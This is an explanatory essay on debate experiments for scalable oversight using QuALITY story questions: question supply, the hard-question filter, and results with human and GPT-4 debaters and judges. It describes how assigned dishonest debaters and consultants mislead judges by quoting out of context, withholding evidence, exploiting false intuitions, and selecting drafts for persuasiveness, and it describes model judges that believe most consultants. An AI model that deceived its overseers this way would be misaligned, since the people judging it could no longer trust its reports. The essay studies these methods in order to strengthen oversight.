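Someone who has judged one debate about a story knows part of the plot and is no longer a naive judge for the next question about it. For human judges, Khan and colleagues therefore ruled out a story once any judge had seen a question about it. They could give language models the same questions in every experiment because the models don't remember earlier debates.

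This left 200 usable questions. The public parts of QuALITY contain 204 Gutenberg texts, so nearly every story must have had at least one question that met all the conditions. The limit was therefore the number of stories, and looser conditions would have added almost no questions.

Khan and colleagues spent most of the supply on working out how to run the experiment. Seven preliminary experiments, which varied the prompts, the debater models and the length of the arguments, used 144 questions. The main test used 47. (Two later experiments used 24 and 32 more, which brings the total to 247, so some stories presumably came up twice.)

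In the main test, human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate. If each question counts as one observation, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{47}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 97%.

This is a cautious way of counting, because several people judged each question. The test produced 953 judgements across four conditions, or about five per question in each condition. How much the extra judgements help depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. With $k$ questions, $m$ judgements per question and a correlation $\rho$ between judgements of the same question, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

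$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{km}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

The error is 4.7 points if all the judges of a question are right or wrong together ($\rho = 1$), and about 2.1 points if their mistakes are unrelated ($\rho = 0$).

The true value of $\rho$ lies somewhere between these extremes. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements per question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose to between 95% and 98%. Pooling can't help if everyone makes the same mistakes, so $\rho$ must be well below 1. Michael and colleagues found that outcomes varied about as much between debates on the same question as across all their debates, which also suggests a low correlation. But few of their questions had more than one debate, so this is only a rough check.

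This problem affects the comparison between debate and consultancy less. Khan and colleagues used the same 47 questions for both, so an unusually easy batch would raise both scores. The human naive baseline of 60% is a weaker point of comparison because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. By the cautious count, its standard error is 10 points.

Michael and colleagues used more questions from each story by giving different participants different questions about it, though each participant judged only one. Debaters also had to read each story only once. The reported averages imply that the 155 debates between people covered about 107 questions from 54 stories. The cautious standard error for their 84% accuracy is 3.5 points.

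Studies with model judges can avoid the shortage by reusing stories, though not all do. Arnesen and colleagues used 433 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at an accuracy near 77%. The smallest sets in *Optimizing for Persuasion* have three questions, so each question counts for a third of the score.

Halving the 4.7-point error for human judges would take four times as many questions, or 188 of the 200. That would have left Khan and colleagues with 12 questions for all their preliminary experiments.

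## Why use these questions when the judge cannot see the story?

The hard label is based on how people did with 45 seconds and a search function. A judge who never sees the story has nothing to search, so easy questions are as difficult as hard ones. Even "Who says 'You're a wizard Harry!'?" can't be answered without the text, unless the judge already knows the line. A researcher who hides the story therefore doesn't need hard questions to keep the judge ignorant, and needs another reason to choose them.

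### Ninety seconds or no access at all

Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds, during which clicking on a quotation scrolled the story to the right place and highlighted the lines. Then everything disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose an answer. This is close to the speed check with arguments added, so the speed votes give some idea of how a judge would do without the arguments.

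The hurried annotators' answers give only a rough idea of how judges would do without a debate, because the judges had twice as much time and half as many answer options. On questions that qualified for the study only because the hurried annotators got them wrong, judges who saw the story but no arguments or quotations were right 70.2% of the time. A debate therefore had less room to help the judges than you would expect from the hurried annotators' answers.

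Parrish and colleagues chose the time limit for their two-turn follow-up after a pilot. In the pilot, judges first answered from the quotations, with or without arguments, and then opened the story for up to five minutes. The better half of the judges spent a median of 117 seconds on the story. The main experiment allowed five minutes in total per judgement, which was enough for most judges to read the arguments and then do some searching themselves.

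Michael and colleagues suspected this was part of the problem. If a judge can learn more by skimming the story than by reading the arguments, it makes sense to skim and ignore the debaters. With the story hidden, the judge has to use what the debaters provide. *Optimizing for Persuasion* gives the same reason for hiding it, and adds that the outcome then depends more on how well the debaters reason.

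Hiding the story also lets researchers use a strong model as the judge. Khan and colleagues first tried to create a gap by having a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between GPT-4 models, but on tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. When the story is hidden, the judge can be as capable as the debaters and still need them. Shah and colleagues call such a judge "artificially limited", since it lacks information but keeps its full ability to reason. Carro and colleagues instead prefer a gap in general capability, because it also covers differences such as persuasiveness.

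Hiding the story makes it harder for the judge to catch misleading quotations. In the timed design, one click shows the lines around a quotation, so a judge can catch a debater who has cut a sentence off before the word "not". A judge without the story has to rely on the opponent to supply the missing words. The judge also needs proof that the quotations are real, so these experiments use verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

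### The argument for the filter

Pang and colleagues introduced the speed check because a question that someone can answer by skimming or searching for a keyword doesn't require understanding the whole text. A similar argument applies to debate. If a keyword search can find the sentence that answers a question, a debater could quote that sentence in the opening statement and settle the debate, whatever the opponent wrote. If the filter removes the questions that hurried readers can answer, it should leave the ones that give debaters something to argue about. Khan and colleagues say they wanted questions that were difficult enough for "non-trivial debates" but still had clear answers.

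The answers are clear because untimed annotators checked them, and they checked easy and hard questions alike. The easy questions have the more reliable answers. The new readers' majority choice matched the gold label on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Individual annotators also rated easy questions answerable and unambiguous slightly more often, 95.1% of the time against 92.8% for hard questions. A researcher who hides the story from the judge and still picks hard questions is therefore accepting somewhat less reliable answers in the hope of better debates.

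### Finding evidence and showing it

That hope depends on hard-to-find evidence also being hard to show to the judge, which may not be true. The speed check measures how hard it is to find the evidence in 45 seconds. A debater in a hidden-passage debate has already read the story and knows roughly where the evidence is, so the debate depends on how hard it is to show that evidence to the judge.

Suppose a question asks why a ship's cook refuses to land on a certain planet. The answer is in a line near the beginning, where another character uses the cook's nickname and mentions a brother's grave. Hurried readers who search for "cook" or the planet's name will miss it, so the question counts as hard. But a debater can quote the line, and the opponent will have little to say against it.

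It can also go the other way. One question in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The correct option is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong option has bounty hunters in place of the masters. As the writers defending the correct option pointed out, the story never mentions bounty hunters. Anyone with a search function can confirm this in seconds by typing "bounty". A judge without the story can't, because no quotation shows that a word is missing. The best the judge can do is notice that the other side, which had every reason to quote a line about bounty hunters, never did. (The writers also found some positive evidence, a line in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine people.)

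Pang and colleagues' counts by question word show no sign that the filter favours questions with long answers. Of the 563 questions that ask who, where, when, how many or how long, 283 (50.3%) are hard, compared with 49.8% of "why" questions. If the filter removed questions that one quotation can settle, it should remove a larger share of the first group than of the second. The question word is a crude guide to what a question needs, though, since about half of the "when" questions only use the word to set the scene ("when this happened, what did she do?").

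The untimed annotators' context ratings are more direct evidence, and they give the argument some support. Annotators judged that answering required at least a long paragraph of context in 81.3% of ratings for hard questions, against 73.9% for easy ones. They judged that it required a third of the text or more in 26.1% of ratings for hard questions, against 21.7% for easy ones. Both differences are in the direction the argument predicts, but they are small. In the remaining 18.7% of ratings for hard questions, annotators judged that a sentence or two was enough. Since the two subsets are almost the same size, hard questions account for roughly 42% of all the "sentence or two" ratings, compared with the 50% expected if the filter had no effect on context.

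The true difference may be larger, because noise in the ratings would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But the ratings can't support the claim that the speed check leaves only questions that need a lot of context.

The speed check does not work as argued, so Michael et al. and Khan et al. add a context condition to the official rule.

### Three hundred words chosen with the answer in hand

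Pang and colleagues ran a test that comes close to separating finding the evidence from showing it. In many of their systems, a retrieval program scored every sentence in the text by its similarity to the question and kept the best ones, up to 300 words, or about 8% of an average text. A second model then read this excerpt and chose an option. The best such system scored 47.4% on the hard development questions.

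They then repeated this with the correct answer, instead of the question, as the search query. A debater similarly searches the story for lines that support an answer chosen in advance. The best score on the hard development questions rose to 77.7%. The same system scored 78.3% on all development questions, so it did almost as well on hard questions as on easy ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that the hard questions are hard only because the evidence is difficult to find, and that a well-chosen excerpt makes them no harder than the others.

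Taking it at face value is a problem because a model trained on excerpts picked for their resemblance to, say, option (b) can learn to choose whichever option looks most like the excerpt, without understanding either. The results fit this suspicion. The top score came from one of the smaller models, which had managed only 36.4% when the question guided the search. Models trained only on RACE, a set of school exam questions with ordinary reading passages, could not have learned this shortcut. The best of them reached 54.1% on the hard questions, about 7 points above the best RACE-only score with the question as the query.

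The RACE-only model also did better on easy questions than on hard ones. Its 59.8% on the whole development set implies about 66% on the easy half. So hard questions may also be harder to answer from a relevant excerpt, though the retrieval program may have found worse excerpts for them. The best score in the test was 15 points below human accuracy, but the models of 2021 were poor at reading comprehension, and similarity to the answer is a poor way to pick evidence. The gap therefore doesn't justify Pang and colleagues' conclusion that QuALITY questions require reasoning over the full text. They also warn that the scores, which depend on knowing the answers, have very limited value in ordinary comparisons.

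### How much of the story a debate reveals

People pick evidence much better than a similarity score does. Michael and colleagues allowed each human debater 250 characters of quotation per round, so the two sides together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round. They also slightly reduced the judge's score for each extra round, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story and remove the gap between judge and debaters.

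Debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story to the judge. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so this was about 970 characters, or roughly 170 words, from both sides combined. With that much of the text, judges were right 84% of the time. The limits on quotation don't fully explain the low share, since debaters left more than a quarter of their allowance unused. In consultancy the share was 5.8%, because sessions ran longer and consultants quoted more per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant needs more evidence because nobody trusts their claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

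These figures are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the context ratings. In about a quarter of the ratings for hard questions, the rater judged that answering requires a third of the text or more, which for these stories would be over 9,000 characters. Debaters presumably summarize much of that text instead of quoting it. A reader may have to follow a character through the whole story to see that she has changed her mind, but a debater can say that she did and quote one line from before and one from after. The evidence for these questions is often spread out, but it seems easy to summarize. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from thousands of examples, may be harder to summarize, and that debates about short stories can't show how a judge would cope with them.

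However, debaters who have the story can still miss the right lines. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates between people that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were language models, blamed the correct side's poor choice of quotations in 67% of their judges' errors. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't use it. Hiding the passage therefore moves some of the difficulty of finding evidence from the judge to the debaters, and to that extent the speed check may still select questions that make debating harder.

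Khan and colleagues also found that in 26% of the errors, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Parrish and colleagues had seen such questions when reviewing the arguments in their two-turn study. For some questions, one answer was plainly right and its defender could point to facts in the text. Others required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some degree, though one was better or more complete. A hurried reader might get either kind wrong. Debaters can argue at length about a story's mood, but their arguments may not lead the judge to the gold label.

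### Answers that a judge could guess

The speed check also removes some of the questions that a judge who can't see the story could answer without hearing any debate. If the options give the answer away, most of the hurried annotators will get it right even if they find nothing in the text, so the question goes into the easy subset.

Pang and colleagues trained some models on the questions and options alone. The best scored 43.3% on the full test set and 38.2% on its hard questions, which implies about 48% on the easy ones. Random guessing would give 25%, so the hard questions still contain some clues to the answer, but clearly fewer than the easy ones.

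For a hidden-passage experiment, this is probably a better reason to use the filter than the argument about quotations. But judges may rarely have much basis for a guess. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. The researchers attributed this to the stories being fiction, which nobody has useful prior knowledge about. That applies to easy questions about the Gutenberg texts as well as hard ones, so it's unclear how much the filter added.

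### Wrong answers that models will defend

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments, and most of their reasons have little to do with the hard filter. The stories they used are about 7,000 tokens long, which gives both sides enough to quote over three rounds, including lines that mislead out of context. Any question about a long text has this advantage. The annotators' quality ratings and distractor votes are also useful, but easy questions have them too.

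Their last reason is that language models seldom concede when defending a wrong answer to a QuALITY question. A debater defending a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, has to slip an error into the working and may then admit it.

Even occasional concessions inflate judge accuracy. If the dishonest debater concedes in a share $c$ of the debates, and the judge is always right in those and right with probability $a$ in the rest, the measured accuracy is

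$$c + (1-c)\,a.$$

If $a$ is 70% and a debater concedes in a fifth of the debates, the judge scores 76%. The extra 6 points come from the debater's honesty, and they would disappear if the model were willing to lie or didn't know its answer was wrong.

Small changes to the instructions can alter $c$. When Khan and colleagues reworded part of the prompt for their consultants, the consultants conceded on an additional 3% of the questions. They advise giving both debaters the same prompt, since a model that learns it has the wrong answer is more likely to concede. They also advise against tuning debaters to raise judge accuracy, because that rewards concessions. Tuning them to win from both sides is safer, since a debater that concedes loses.

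The hard filter may help a little here. When at least three of five hurried readers miss the answer, some wrong option has usually looked right to someone, and a model should find that option easier to defend. But the wrong option that hurried readers pick most often may not be the best distractor, which careful readers chose. Khan and colleagues' comparison of QuALITY with other datasets gives no reason to think that a model would concede more often on QuALITY's easy questions than on its hard ones.

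## What happened when people debated the questions?

People debated QuALITY questions in three experiments at New York University. In the two from 2022, judges could search the story, and written arguments did not make them more accurate. In the third, from 2023, judges never saw the story and were right more often with two opposing debaters than with one consultant.

### One argument for each side

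For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers. Each writer read a story and defended one assigned option per question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The researchers didn't tell the writers which options were right, though they would usually know from reading the story. For each judge who picked their option, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if the option was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

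The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, each with 90 seconds of access to the story. Over three rounds, the judges alternated between three conditions in a random, balanced order. In one they had only the text, in another they also had the quotations both writers had chosen, and in the third they had the writers' arguments as well. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

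Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, according to how the wrong option had qualified for the study.

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Text only | Text and quotations | Text, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

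About half the questions belong in the first row, so overall accuracy was between 65% and 69% with the text alone, 73% or 74% with quotations, and 70% or 71% with quotations and arguments. Quotations raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 or 3 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpret as no clear effect.

The condition with quotations alone is already a kind of debate, because each quotation came from someone who was trying to win. It resembles Irving and colleagues' trial with handwritten digits, in which two programs revealed pixels and offered no arguments. So the study is evidence against the writers' prose, and says little against letting opponents choose the evidence. (It doesn't show that opponents choose better evidence than a neutral reader would, since no neutral reader chose any.)

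The judges may not have read much of the arguments. They took a median of 57 seconds when they had the arguments and 54 seconds when they had only the quotations. Two 500-character arguments come to about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read, so judges who read both in full must have given up most of their searching. More time didn't seem to help, though. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy with the arguments hardly changed.

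Some judges also distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them partway through. The two groups were about equally accurate. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges 1.2 points more likely to choose the option it supported, and every extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length didn't help judges identify the right answer.

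Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently and had no chance to rebut each other.

### Adding rebuttals

Parrish and colleagues tested that explanation in the two-turn study. They hired ten new writers (twelve, according to an appendix) to write rebuttals, each answering one of the existing arguments. As before, writers earned more for persuading a judge of a wrong answer.

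The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the better half. Judges had five minutes, with the story open, to answer based on the first arguments, and another five to answer again after seeing the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, judges saw the quotations without the accompanying arguments.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider with "abstain" in the middle. At first, abstaining paid 15 cents, while a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, so a judge should answer when at least 60% sure. The judges were overconfident, so the researchers changed the payments to make abstaining the better choice below 75% confidence.

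After the rebuttals, the results were as follows.

| Payments | Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from 60% sure | Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Answer from 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Answer from 75% sure | Quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Answer from 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

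With the first set of payments, judges were slightly less accurate when they read the arguments. With the second, the arguments made no difference to accuracy. Rebuttals changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either case. After removing abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of arguments, rebuttals or payments on accuracy. But the degrees of freedom in a related test imply that they had only 13 judges, so they could have missed an effect of a few percentage points in either direction.

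Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers graded the texts for four stories, and every type of argument and rebuttal averaged above 7 out of 10. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But nobody could reply to a rebuttal. On the question about the alien ship and the bounty hunters, one writer called the correct argument deceptive for leaving out the ill intent of the ship's masters, who the writer said were "likely bounty hunters". The person accused of deception had no chance to ask where the story said so.

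Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions. Within a year, two of them were on a team collecting debates on the same dataset under quite different rules.

### Judges who could ask but not look

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. Human debaters stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of the time.

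A debate started with the judge stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then commented or asked questions and the debaters replied in turn, repeating this until the judge chose to stop. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including quotations. The debaters saw the judge's probabilities after every round, so they knew whether they were winning.

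In one published transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the debaters argued over why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wants them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The debater for the wrong answer quoted Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a report that two arrested Cubans blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. After this first round, the judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer.

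The judge asked the honest debater to show that the fat Russian was Pashkov, and asked the dishonest debater to quote the rest of the sale scene. The honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat, and then one in which he plants an invoice from the Cubans in a stolen car. When the judge asked again for the sale scene, the dishonest debater quoted the lines in which that invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. By then the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge believed it.

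#### How the scoring worked

Judges received a score for each debate and competed on a leaderboard, although their hourly pay didn't depend on it. The score was

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the gold label and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. In the Pashkov debate, stopping at different points would have given these scores:

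| Judge stops after | Probability on the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 30% | $\log_2(0.30) = -1.74$ |
| Round 2 | 60% | $\log_2(0.60) - 0.05 = -0.79$ |
| Round 3 | 99% | $\log_2(0.99) - 0.10 = -0.11$ |

The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge is really 80% sure. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of

$$0.8\log_2(0.8) + 0.2\log_2(0.2) \approx -0.72.$$

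If the judge reports 95% instead, the expected score falls to about −0.92, because the large loss in the one case in five where the judge is wrong outweighs the small gain in the other four. The penalty of 0.05 per round is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should still continue if another round is likely to bring them to 92%.

#### Eighty-four per cent against seventy-four

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates (155 in a supplementary table) and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If each session is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. Debate probably helped, but the size of the effect is only roughly known.

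Judges in consultancy made mistakes mainly when the consultant was lying. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy implies that they were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants.

The benefit of debate therefore depends on how often the lone adviser is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing consultants to defend answers they wouldn't endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, and favours a baseline in which the consultant chooses the answer. Suppose the consultant is right with probability $r$ and judges react as they did in 2023. Their accuracy is then

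$$0.88\,r + 0.60\,(1-r),$$

which reaches 84% when $r$ is about 0.86. An adviser who had read the story and picked an answer in good faith might well be right that often. Judges would also trust such an adviser more, so an even lower $r$ might be enough. The 2023 result supports debate as a protection against advisers who may be trying to deceive.

Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long, based on the number of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round than consultants did, and multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round gives debates about 89% as much text as consultancies.

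Judges in debates also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. Michael and colleagues grouped final judgements by the judge's stated confidence, in bands of ten percentage points, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 points in debates and 17 in consultancies. But in both, judges were overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

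Those confident mistakes lowered scores sharply under the scoring rule. Judges in consultancy averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by declaring 50% at the outset and stopping. Four rounds of penalties account for at most 0.2 of the consultancy average. Without them, it is still no better than −1.04, while a judge who reported 74% confidence every time would have averaged −0.83. Debate judges averaged −0.89 with penalties included, which is better than the score for declaring 50% at the outset.

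#### Conditions that changed along the way

Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, so they couldn't randomly assign sessions to the two conditions over the whole period. The mix of participants also changed during that time. By the time consultancies began, participants had months of practice with debates. That experience may have made them better judges in general, but they had less practice at questioning a consultant, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Six of the 19 participants were also researchers on the project and knew what it was meant to test.

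The researchers checked whether differences between judges could explain the result. In a statistical model that allowed for each judge's skill, judges were still more accurate in debate than in consultancy, though the difference was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.0487). The model estimates that a typical judge would be about 86% accurate in debate and 75% in consultancy. It can't correct for changes in the debaters or for what each judge learned over the summer.

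#### What went wrong when judges erred

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of error in the sessions where the judge was wrong, often more than one per session. Their percentages are consistent with 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies, so each session accounts for about four percentage points.

In 11 of the debates that judges decided wrongly (46%), the honest debater failed to use important evidence when it was needed. Judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38%, and the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition in 29%. Judges also stopped some debates too soon, ending a quarter of the wrongly decided ones after one round, before either side could answer the other, and another 8% right after switching sides themselves. Requiring one more round in these cases would be an easy fix. The researchers suspect that judges stopped early because another round took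 more effort and also lost them points.

In 13 (52%) of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, participants discussed tactics for withholding and obtaining evidence. A consultant who was asked for evidence on the other side could say that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. This sometimes worked, but the judge had to guess where to look, whereas in a debate the opposing debater already knew.

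Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of the mistakes the honest side made, and more skilled consultants to hide evidence more successfully. Debate would then improve with skill, while consultancy would get worse. They acknowledge that the dishonest debater would improve too, and a list of past errors can't show which side would gain more.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers also had GPT-4 debate or act as consultant before human judges, who were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. With people instead of GPT-4 in these roles, judges' accuracy was 6 points higher in debate and 6 points lower in consultancy, as predicted. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined 12-point shift has a standard error of about 8 points.

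GPT-4 was poor as both a debater and a consultant. It quoted about a third as much new material per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. As a consultant, it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Judges also found that asking it to summarise the whole story sometimes revealed the answer. These results come from an early model with a prompt that the researchers may not have optimised enough, and are now mostly of historical interest.

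### Why the studies disagree

The main results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent to a single adviser helps the judge. They had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so well-chosen quotations may also account for much of their judges' 84% accuracy.

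The procedures differed in many other ways.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quoted passages only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | As long as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly members of a university debate team |
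| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The same pool as the debaters |
| Compared with | Text alone; text and quotations | Text and quotations | One consultant |

The question sets also differed, and the first two studies selected their questions less strictly. Because all of this changed at once, the better result can't be attributed to any single difference. Michael and colleagues point to the hidden story, the open-ended length and the judge's questions.

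The judge's questions probably aren't essential. Khan and colleagues ran debates between language models with and without questions from the judge, and human judges did better than in consultancy in both cases. Those debates lasted a fixed three rounds, so judges don't need to control the length either. Carro and colleagues also used three fixed turns per debater and no questions. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement.

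The number of rounds alone is also a weak explanation, as an average of 2.7 is not far above two. The debaters' expectations for those rounds may matter more. In the 2023 debates, someone who misrepresented the story had to face an opponent who knew it, and then defend the claim in the next round. In the two-turn study, no one had to defend an argument they had written, and rebuttals received no reply.

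Access to the story could matter because judges who can search it have less reason to rely on the debaters. But the first two studies are still informative, because their judges had room to improve. In the single-turn study, judges with the text and quotations were right about 73% of the time. Careful readers do considerably better than that even on the hard subset, and the arguments didn't close any of the gap.

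That leaves two plausible causes that always occur together. Debate helped human judges when they couldn't look up the answer and the debaters had to answer each other over several rounds, but not when judges could search and nobody had to defend an argument after it was attacked. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the 2023 transcripts to new judges and letting half of them search the story for 90 seconds. Showing another group only the quotations would test whether the debaters' prose contributed anything.

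## What happened when language models debated them?

GPT-4 was a poor debater in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Within months, Khan and colleagues had a newer version of the model argue about similar questions, and this time people judged clearly more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Other researchers later trained models to debate or searched for prompts that made them debate better.

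All of these experiments hide the story from the judge, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Khan and colleagues (2024) | Radhakrishnan (2023) | Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | *Optimizing for Persuasion* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 2 | Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5 in three sizes |
| Judge | People, or untrained models | Claude 2, trained during the experiment | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on people's verdicts | An untrained model |
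| Exchange | Three rounds, both sides writing at once | One argument each | Two rounds, both sides writing at once | Apparently two rounds, one side after the other |
| Length limit | 150 words per argument | None on quotations | None stated | 150 words per argument |
| How the debaters improved | Picking the best of 16 drafts | Reinforcement learning | Training on debates against themselves | Evolving the prompts |

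Because of these differences and the different question sets, higher accuracy in one study doesn't mean its debaters were better. Comparisons within each study are more informative, and they have stayed more relevant than the absolute figures, which come from models now several generations old.

### Sixteen drafts for every argument

In Khan and colleagues' debates, both debaters see the transcript so far and write their next arguments at the same time. The three rounds give each side time to attack the other's opening and then answer the other's attack. The judge then reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer.

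In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo writes 16 drafts of every argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which has no access to the story, estimates how persuasive the judge would find each draft, and only the highest-scoring one goes into the transcript. Nobody tells this copy which answer is right. The method therefore selects for persuasiveness alone, and researchers could use it on questions whose answers they don't know.

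Debaters put quotations between special markers. A program compares each one with the story and labels it verified if it matches exactly, or unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

The researchers added word limits after noticing that model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. They asked for about 100 words and threw out drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150. A consultant may write up to 300 words per round, so debates and consultancies have the same maximum of 900 words.

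Khan and colleagues chose 21 human judges for the main test from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, again without using the correct answers. In half of the conditions, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant after each round. In the others, the judge read a finished transcript, in which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant.

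Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The difference was statistically significant when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when they asked their own questions (p = 0.048). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy. These figures all come from the same 47 questions, but debate also led to higher accuracy than consultancy on a larger set of 400, with every judge model tested.

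Selecting among 16 drafts probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better here than in 2023. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used an ordinary GPT-4 with no selection, and humans who read finished debate transcripts were at least 86% accurate in that pilot and in every later one. The first pilot had only 32 questions, so its standard error is about 6 points. Still, the prompts, the fixed number of rounds and the stricter choice of questions are more likely explanations. A fixed length prevents judges from ending debates too early, as they often did in 2023.

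Human judges were also more cautious about their own reliability than in 2023. They were underconfident in debates. They made 65% of their judgements on finished debates with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy.

### A judge who believes almost every consultant

Much of debate's 22-point advantage with model judges, compared with 10 points with human judges, comes from a weakness in the model judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo sided with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers on this follow-up work also gives a figure of about 90% and calls the judge far too exploitable.

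A judge like this can't score well, whatever the consultants write. Let $w$ be the share of consultancies in which the judge believes the consultant. Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so if $w$ is above one half, some of that belief must go to wrong answers. The best case is a judge who believes every honest consultant and makes errors only on the dishonest ones, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1.5 - w.$$

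A judge that sides with the consultant 90% of the time can score at most 60%, so a result of 54% is not surprising. Human judges scored 78%, so they can't have sided with the consultant more than 72% of the time. The comparison with human judges is therefore a better guide to what a second debater adds.

The same limit affects one of Khan and colleagues' best-known findings, that judges become less accurate as consultants become more persuasive. They measure a consultant's persuasiveness by $w$ itself. A consultant who always wins leaves the judge at exactly 50%, so accuracy has to fall eventually. It could have risen first if picking the most persuasive drafts had mainly helped consultants arguing for the right answer, but it helped the dishonest consultants more. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already argue well for right answers, and so have more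 room to improve at defending wrong ones.

### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

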